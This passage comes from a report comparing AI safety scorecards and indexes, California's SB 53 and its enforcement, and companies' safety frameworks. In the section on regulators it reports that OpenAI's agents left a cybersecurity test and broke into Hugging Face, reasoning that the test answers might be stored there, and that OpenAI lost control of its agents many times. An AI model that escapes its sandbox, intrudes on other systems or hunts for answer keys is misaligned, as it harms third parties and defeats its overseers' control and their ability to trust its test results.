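Alleged breaches are much harder to judge when a company reads its commitment narrowly. An outsider can argue about the ordinary meaning of the words, but the company usually controls the technical information needed to check whether its exemption applies. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. Until one does, a tracker should record that the company adopted a doubtful reading and include the company's reply alongside the criticism.

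### How SB 53 changed the stakes

When xAI exceeded its limit in August 2025, it broke a voluntary promise and risked little beyond embarrassment. The following month, California enacted SB 53, which made such promises legally binding from January 2026. Companies' frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids companies from making misleading statements about their compliance.

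Johnston told Fortune that the law sets a very low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains why the law takes this approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be wrong, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design and disclose their own risk management, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

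The new legal duty makes it important for a tracker to identify which document is legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Since the compliance framework is the one with legal force, removing the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy probably did little to change Anthropic's legal obligations.

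OpenAI also has two documents, while Google has kept to one. The February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex was based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September allegation about the missing tiers was based on its Frontier Governance Framework, which did not exist until May. If an entry recorded only that OpenAI "broke its framework", readers could not tell which promise was at issue.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. For the missing tiers, a court could fine OpenAI up to $3 million if it counted each of the three releases as one violation, or up to $12 million if it counted each missing tier in four categories for all three models. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so even $12 million would be less than 0.002% of the company's value. A formal finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably matter more to the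 company than the fine.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's flexibility is a strength because policymakers can't define the best standards for a technology that changes this fast. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

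She also warns that audits alone wouldn't be enough. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework requires so little. Calvin is more hopeful about audits. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, could have moved the state towards mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent a loss of control.

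### Whether regulators have acted

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is responsible for enforcing SB 53. After the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, his office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Bonta described plans for an AI accountability programme in an interview for Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The investigation he discussed concerned sexually explicit images that xAI's chatbot had produced of people without their consent, and it had little to do with safety frameworks.

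A public investigation of OpenAI's safety practices began only after an actual attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the agents to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment.

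Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. In the same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general's office served a subpoena on the company at the end of September. In its announcement, the office added that it was still monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

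California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has yet to test these claims, which are unusually direct about safety culture at a frontier AI company.

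The lawsuit differs from the Midas Project's complaints. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and its opening pages concern the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. SB 53 could still come up in the case, because California's unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices in general. But no regulator has publicly penalised a company under SB 53 for any of the five cases above.

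The attack makes the February allegation look more serious. That allegation concerned protection against misaligned models inside OpenAI, and in July Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented that protection. But the disputed safeguards might not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running on experimental models in a test environment, which safeguards for large-scale internal deployment might not have covered.

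The lawsuit could eventually bring out internal documents that no tracker could obtain, but even the state has had difficulty getting them. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

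## What public evidence can and cannot show

Scorers can't force companies to disclose information, so they often can't tell why public evidence is missing. If a scorer finds no evidence that a company monitors for insider threats, the company may not be doing so, may be doing so without disclosing it, or may have described it in a document the scorer missed.

### Practices that companies don't disclose

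In their study of companies' White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave a 0 both when they found no evidence and when they found a document that proved too little. They note that companies take old documents down and put others several layers deep in their websites. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing proof and still score 0 on them.

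A scorer can count an undisclosed practice as absent, leave it out of the calculation, or treat it as unknown and report a range. In a hypothetical scorecard with ten indicators, Company A publishes evidence on all ten, showing that it follows six of the practices and neglects four. Company B publishes evidence on only five, showing that it follows four of those five.

| Treatment of an undisclosed practice | Company A | Company B | Higher score |
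| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as zero | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% | A |
| Leave it out | 6/10 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% | B |
| Treat it as unknown | 60% | 40% to 90% | Undecided |

In reality, B is ahead if it follows at least three of the five practices it keeps quiet about.

Leaving out practices that lack public evidence is the easiest scoring rule to exploit. If B withdrew the document that shows its one failure, its score would rise from 80% to 100%. Wang and colleagues and SaferAI both remove that incentive by scoring such practices as zero. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, another version of SaferAI's paper. They argue that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly.

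A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that have it usually disclose it. Suppose half of all companies have a practice, and those without it publish nothing about it. If 90% of the companies that have it disclose it, a silent company has a 9% chance of having it, so a score of zero is probably correct. If only 10% disclose it, the chance is 47%, so a zero is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Reward schemes for reporting flaws are more like the 90% case, and defences against hackers are more like the 10% case.

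When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, for example, some commenters thought it underrated Google's security. One critic said the security scores seemed reversed, since large technology companies had spent years protecting valuable systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were still start-ups. Another commenter said that Google used physical security keys for logging in, and that some other companies didn't reliably do even that. Stein-Perlman replied that he also had the impression that Google was better, but that objective indicators based on public information could hardly capture it, and he asked for suggestions.

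The commenter who had mentioned the keys didn't know what a good checklist would contain either. Another reader couldn't think of any demonstration that would fully prove a company's security, but would have been fairly persuaded if a company had set up a server that withstood attacks by well-funded testers. On the rebuilt site, Google DeepMind has the highest security score, at only 5%. Stein-Perlman warns on the home page that some important variables are hard to measure.

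The White House study gave Google one of three possible points for protecting model weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic two each. If the commenters were right, two separate projects underrated Google for the same reason, so their agreement was not evidence that either was correct. But the commenters relied largely on Google's reputation, which public evidence can't confirm either.

Companies also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with safety. Stein-Perlman's published questions for the companies included one about what Anthropic owed its investors. A reader pointed out that answering it in writing without long consultation with lawyers would be a terrible idea, so silence on such a question is hardly evidence of anything.

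Companies sometimes publish missing information later. OpenAI had promised a public scorecard showing a model's risk level in each category. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that no category was above medium, and it published the level for each category in a system card that August. A scorer would have given OpenAI a 0 in June and a 1 in September, even though the tests were quite possibly the same.

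### Scoring promises or conduct

Some critics think safety frameworks are the wrong thing to score. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without testing it for dangerous capabilities and without a real safety plan. A commenter on LessWrong replied that other companies' frameworks seemed fake and powerless, and that many were propaganda. On this view, a company with no framework may do less harm than one with a reassuring framework. This view also holds that a company's lobbying shows how responsible it is better than its framework does.

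Stein-Perlman shared some of this pessimism but thought frameworks were still informative. A company that plans to test how well its safeguards resist attack is probably thinking harder about misuse than one that only plans to lower its model's score on a biology test. A framework's failure to mention misaligned models is also informative.

Stein-Perlman and the commenter disagreed mainly about the risk itself. The commenter didn't believe that anything a company was likely to do would make it safe to build AI much smarter than people, and so thought the differences between frameworks hardly mattered. Stein-Perlman thought they did matter, because better preparation could reduce the risk. The commenter still faulted xAI for missing its own deadline for updating its framework.

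Stein-Perlman has been closer to the critics on commitments. When someone proposed a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety, he objected that it would discourage them from making clear promises. Another reader suggested a table with different colours for practices a company had never promised, had promised, and had carried out, so that making a promise would at least count for more than saying nothing. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but he thought nearly all commitments were so weak or vague that a company could keep them and still be unsafe, and that scorers should focus on something else.

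The main advantage of a stated rule is that outsiders can check it. xAI's limit on lying may have been a poor safeguard, but because xAI had published it, anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. Stelling and colleagues add that the value of a framework depends on its purpose. Flexible wording is reasonable if a company is using the framework to develop its own methods, but it defeats the purpose if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to it. They find that current frameworks are better suited to internal learning, although laws such as SB 53 rely on them for accountability.

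Scoring conduct also means relying on company documents, because most of what outsiders know about a company's safety tests comes from its own reports. In his AI Lab Watch newsletter, Stein-Perlman complains that these reports mostly don't support the companies' safety claims, on hacking as well as biology. OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models didn't do well enough on professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have worried it.

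One of Stein-Perlman's examples from Anthropic involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous model, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from that previous model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman assumed that the company had got less out of the model than METR had. If so, the testing method changed the older model's score by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

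Anthropic had also said that Sonnet 3.7 did so well on one biology test that the test could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported scores below the test's threshold and didn't repeat the warning.

A bad test can still lead to a correct conclusion. Outside researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests and got far higher scores, but the model still turned out not to be dangerous. A scorer who gives a point for publishing test results, or for being right about the model, would give Meta the point even though its reasoning was flawed.

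Readers often lack the information they need to judge a test. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with the STREAM reporting framework, and recommended more transparency where reporting was limited.

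Evidence of a company's conduct can also contradict a good written policy. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Neither SaferAI nor the White House researchers could have taken this into account, because both excluded outside reports. This is a serious gap for a culture researcher, who needs to know whether staff dare to use the policy.

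### How far scorers agree

Two people can read the same document and score it differently. Stein-Perlman scored the companies for AI Lab Watch alone, so nobody knows how closely a second scorer would have agreed with him. At SaferAI, reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already given, which tends to produce more agreement than scoring independently.

The White House study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index each had two people score everything independently. The index is a Stanford-led project that gives companies points for disclosing facts about their models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the index's two scorers agreed in two editions.

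| Project | Who scored | Scores given twice | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | None | None | None |
| SaferAI | One researcher per dimension, then two reviewers | None independently | Not reported | None |
| White House study | Two researchers | 480 | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Transparency index, 2023 | Two researchers | 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.68 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | Two researchers | 1,400 | 85.3% | 0.70 |

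As with the White House study, the estimates of kappa (agreement beyond chance) assume that both scorers gave points at about the same rate as in the final results, which was 37% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. At those rates, the scorers would have agreed by chance 53% of the time in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

The index probably did better because its questions are easier. Deciding whether a company has disclosed the size of its training data is simpler than deciding whether it has "empowered" a team. Wang and colleagues attribute their own disagreements largely to ambiguous commitments and to differences in how much detail the companies gave.

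Better evidence doesn't seem to have raised the index's agreement rate much. In 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves. In 2024 they asked the companies for a report covering every indicator, partly to make scoring less subjective, and the rate barely changed. The set of companies had changed, so the two years aren't fully comparable, but the result suggests that most of the remaining disagreement was about what the indicators required.

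Stelling and colleagues say they went over their scores until disagreements were minimal. In this version of their paper, however, five of the eight companies' governance scores mentioned in the discussion differ from those in the results table. OpenAI has 39% in one place and 35% in the other, and G42 has 42% and 38%. The higher figures are probably left over from an earlier round of scoring, which suggests how much such scores can change. A four-point change in governance changes a company's overall score by one point, which is the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

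### How companies respond to being scored

A company that wants a better score can become safer, publish more about what it already does, or reword its rules so that they are easier to meet.

The best evidence that outside assessment changes what companies build comes from face recognition. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2017 audit that found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as the original ones. Five companies are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the first audit had more effect than general progress in the field. The auditors tested the products directly, so companies could not improve their results by writing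 about their products.

An index can also work indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology companies on users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

Scorers who work from documents have more trouble telling safer practice from fuller disclosure, and the effect of disclosure can be large. The transparency index's average score rose from 37 to 58 in the roughly six months between its first two editions. Companies in the second edition released information they hadn't previously made public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, although the researchers scored the same model, Jurassic-2, both times, and the way it was built can't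 have changed in between. OpenAI, also scored on the same model both times, gained one point.

A jump like AI21's is a success in a transparency index, but on a safety scorecard it would look like a large improvement in safety, even if the company had only disclosed more about its existing practices. Scorers could reduce this confusion by recording when a practice began as well as when the company published it.

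Companies can also stop disclosing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of about 41, down from the previous edition. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, which explains part of the fall, but some companies did withdraw information. AI21, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

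Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers. They conclude that a score depends a good deal on how much effort a company puts into being scored. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If that's right, pressure from a scorecard will mostly work on the companies at the bottom.

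Rewording is the easiest response to document. Stelling and colleagues list several changes that Google DeepMind made in version 3.0 of its framework. The previous version named three internal councils that might review safety decisions, and the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The company also removed its example of a dangerous acceleration, a doubling in the pace of AI research. Both changes make it harder for an outsider to show that Google DeepMind has broken a rule.

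xAI's case is more striking. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and in August it published a final framework without them.

These cases don't show that either company was trying to please a scorer. SaferAI rewards firm wording, so changes like these lower both companies' scores with it. The companies may have made the changes because they feared legal liability, wanted flexibility, or found that the old rule was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell a weakened rule from a corrected one unless the company gives its reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it dropped its promise to pause.

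A commitment tracker has the opposite bias from SaferAI's, since Anthropic's compliance framework is so thin that the company could easily earn a clean record on it. Rating the quality of a promise separately from whether the company kept it would make vague wording much less rewarding, because a company that weakened its rules to avoid a breach would lose points for quality.

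## How they compare with the larger indexes

Most of the smaller scorecards rely on what companies choose to publish. Two larger projects also ask the companies for information and have more people to assess the answers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on how responsibly they develop and release their models. A Stanford-led university team scores them on how much they disclose.

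### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and recorded it in grading sheets covering nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode.

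The index groups its indicators into six domains. Each expert reviews the domains that suit their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, rather than scoring single indicators. The standard is absolute, so all nine companies could fail. Indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on its whistleblowing policy. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

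| Company | Overall | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
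| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The current harms category includes results on safety benchmarks and, new in this edition, serious incidents and military work. The existential safety category covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

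Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 points and received a C+. A C+ evidently starts at 2.3, so a later drop of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's grade, although the text of the 2026 report still gives it a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the seven reviewers agreed.

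The company survey is the index's main advantage over scorecards that use only public documents. The institute sent 35 questions to all nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one.

A company's reply can show whether a policy missing from its public documents exists. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, which public documents alone could not have established. It also disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the company had been using the model widely in-house for some time. Google DeepMind and Meta, which have not published whistleblowing policies, supplied some details of their arrangements.

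The institute can't verify the answers, though. For example, Anthropic reported that it had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its framework, and the grading sheet includes this based only on the company's statement.

Some of the indicators don't measure how a company handles risk. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Another records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but no leader of the other eight companies did. A company's position on a prohibition need not match how carefully it handles risk. Z.ai's grades for risk assessment and governance suggest that a company can support a prohibition and still be careless.

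Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. A panel with that outlook would probably grade every company lower, which would affect the absolute grades more than the ranking.

Mistral's complaint does concern the order. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to indicators of a developer's control over its model after release. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which it could have written for an open model.

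For a culture researcher, the closest indicator is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". It covers whether employees feel they can safely report AI safety concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, outside reports and past incidents. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies with no record at all. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. It also leaves out what companies spend on protecting model weights, a figure they rarely disclose. AI Lab Watch and the White House study, however, both tried to score weight security.

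### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored thirteen developers of such models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices for its transparency index. According to the center's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports. The center compiled reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, though Anthropic and Mistral had written their own in 2024. The researchers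 used an AI agent to find documents they had missed, and checked everything it found.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and was the only company to disclose information for six of the indicators. The top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

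The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may well demand this kind of documentation. Companies that filed a report generally scored higher, but Anthropic beat OpenAI without filing one. It disclosed everything OpenAI did and more, except for a reward scheme for reporting flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

OpenAI's score fell 14 points from 2024, Meta's fell 29 and Mistral's fell 37, partly because of the new indicators. Mistral's defence of open models wouldn't help it much here, because the researchers scored it on Mistral Medium 3, a closed model, and the five developers with open flagship models averaged more than the eight with closed ones.

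Only a small part of this index concerns safety. Five indicators cover risks and five cover the measures a company takes against them, including measures to prevent model theft. Other parts of the index have single indicators on subjects such as risk thresholds and whistleblower protection. Twenty indicators concern training data and nine concern computing power, including the water a company used to train its model.

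### The projects side by side

| Project | What it scores | Who scores | Information from companies | Companies | Indicators | Evidence for each cell | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions its author recommends | One person | Occasional corrections | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek | Seven categories of indicators | Yes | April 2024, May 2025; last update September 2025 |
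| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Seoul promises and the quality of frameworks | The Midas Project | None requested, as far as is known | 16 original signatories | No published count known | Details for each company | February 2025 |
| White House study | White House promises of 2023–24 | Two researchers, with two more to settle disagreements | None beyond published documents | 16 signatories | 30 | Yes | Evidence to December 2024 |
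| SaferAI | Written safety frameworks | Two researchers and two reviewers | None beyond the frameworks | 12 companies with frameworks | 65 | Yes | October 2024, July 2025, spring 2026 |
| Watchtower | Policy changes and alleged breaches | The Midas Project | Some replies to questions | No fixed list | None | Yes, for each entry | Continuous |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices, plans and results | Seven outside experts | Survey, answered by 5 of 9 | The nine graded above | 37 | Evidence for each cell, but grades only for domains | July 2025, December 2025, July 2026, and one earlier edition |
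| Transparency index | Disclosure | University researchers | Reports from 7 of 13 | The thirteen named above | 100 | Yes, in a report on each company | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 |

The choice of what to score can matter more than the quality of the scoring. IBM has by far the best record on the transparency index, but METR lists it as one of six original Seoul signatories that have no safety framework. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, so IBM was almost certainly one of them.

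Both results can be right. Only one of the 100 transparency indicators covers whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. A company with no thresholds could lose that point and still score 95, but thresholds are central to what the companies promised in Seoul. A transparency index can also count as disclosure a company's statement that it does not do something. In 2024, for example, several companies added to their disclosures by stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

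IBM signed the commitments, and since it documents so much else, it should have had little trouble writing a short framework to explain why its models were safe. The framework could have argued that IBM's Granite models, built for business customers, are too weak to need such thresholds.

### Which companies the projects leave out

The six projects with a fixed list of companies cover 29 in total, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all six. xAI appears in five, and twelve companies appear in one.

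The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly from a public leaderboard of model capabilities on 11 April 2026. It also considered continued investment in frontier models and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date.

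This method leaves out nine of the sixteen companies in the Seoul tracker: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. The index does cover Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign the Seoul commitments.

An index of frontier companies can reasonably leave out Samsung, but the Seoul tracker is the only project in the table that covers it, so readers must rely on that tracker to check whether Samsung kept its promise. G42 is easier to follow because SaferAI rates its framework. Both larger indexes leave Microsoft out of their latest editions, which is a more serious omission because the company has a framework and appears in four of the smaller projects.

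Companies can therefore be absent from an index for different reasons. Samsung is absent from the AI Safety Index because the institute didn't select it, Nvidia is absent from the Seoul tracker because it wasn't an original signatory, and Mistral is absent from SaferAI's 2025 ratings because it had no framework to rate. Only Mistral's absence is evidence about how the company handles risk, and a researcher who merged the data sets and left all three cells blank would lose that evidence.

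### Which scores are still current

AI Lab Watch lasted about seventeen months. The Future of Life Institute dates the site's last update to 15 September 2025, and the last update to its companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to 1 September. The newsletter also stopped that month, although Reletter still listed it as "Active" nine months later.

The Seoul tracker's last known grades date from February 2025. Johnston had intended to keep them current, so a visitor could easily assume they are more recent. The Midas Project has kept working on breaches and policy changes, which may be a better use of a small staff's time, but the letter grades don't reflect its new findings.

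The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report partly fills the gap. One indicator shows whether seven of the sixteen original signatories had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had, but Mistral and Z.ai had not, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. There is no such update for the other nine.

SaferAI has done better than either of these projects. The institute's report describes its ratings as updated in July 2026.

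The last three editions of the AI Safety Index came out five and seven months apart, and on that schedule a fifth is due around the end of 2026. The Stanford team calls its index annual, but its editions came out seven and then nineteen months apart. The latest edition took the team a year. The team's AI agent improved the search for documents but could not replace the researchers. Agents are much more capable now, so they may reduce the work of keeping a small scorecard current, though people would still have to check the agents' findings and decide on the scores.

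New editions can also contain old evidence. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 among its models, although xAI had released Grok 4 five months before the index came out. The July 2026 safety index cites version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework for at least one indicator, although version 3.1 had come out in April. It assesses OpenAI on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Its evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

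### How quickly scores change

The three latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* show roughly how fast a score goes out of date. The first column comes from the summer 2025 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
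| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

The top three companies stayed in the same order throughout, and Anthropic's score barely changed over the year. xAI's score fell by nearly half. Its year-old score would have placed it above Meta, but it is now well below. Old scores are least reliable for companies in the lower half of the table.

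Not all of this movement reflects what companies did. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, though it failed the safety frameworks domain every time. Its risk assessment grade went from F to D and back to F. Changes in the evidence or in the reviewers' judgement are at least as likely to explain this as the company changing its conduct and then changing it back.

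Anthropic's stable score is misleading in a different way. Between the second and third editions in the table, the company dropped its promise to pause development. One reviewer wrote that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers also praised the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which probably outweighed the dropped promise in the grading. Someone who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become slightly stronger.

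### Staff, money and a subpoena

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without funding or an organisation behind it, and nobody has taken over the scoring since he stopped. The safety index still uses his list of companies' safety research, but the institute's staff have had to add everything published since his last update, as well as research from companies he didn't cover.

A larger team can also cope better than someone who runs a scorecard alone when a scorer takes a job at a company being scored, because colleagues can review that person's work. Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's lead researchers, started a role at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose that they had finalised all the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead researcher, independently reviewed his contributions.

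Small organisations are also more exposed to legal costs. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it in recent months, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

The Midas Project received one of the subpoenas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston said that OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Landymore reports in Futurism that Johnston was alarmed when someone came to his home to serve the papers. Johnston said OpenAI also wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to.

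Jason Kwon, speaking for OpenAI, said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence in the Musk case. When Encode, another recipient, complained, he said that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure.

A company in a lawsuit with a rival may have good reason to ask whether the rival is paying its critics. Anyone who uses a watchdog's scores also has a legitimate interest in who funds it, and the simplest way for the watchdog to address that is to publish a list of its donors. But OpenAI didn't need the names of former employees to find out who funded The Midas Project. If Johnston's description is accurate, that part of the request went well beyond the concern Kwon described.

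Outsiders learn how a company treats staff who raise concerns largely from those staff. Some will be less willing to talk to a watchdog if the company might later demand a record of the conversation, which could limit the evidence available on safety culture. The Seoul tracker uses published policies, so it can work without confidential sources.

After the subpoena, The Midas Project still accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, first in February 2026 and again in September. The Seoul grades were already months out of date when OpenAI served the subpoena, so it doesn't explain why they are so old.

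### What the older scores miss

The table below compares the dates of some later policy changes with the last known date of each set of scores. "In time" means that a change came early enough for the scorers to consider it, though they may not have.

| Change | Date | Seoul tracker (February 2025) | AI Lab Watch (September 2025) | AI Safety Index (evidence to 3 June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
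| xAI replaced its draft framework | August 2025 | Missed | In time | In time |
| Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance | Shortly before January 2026 | Missed | Missed | In time |
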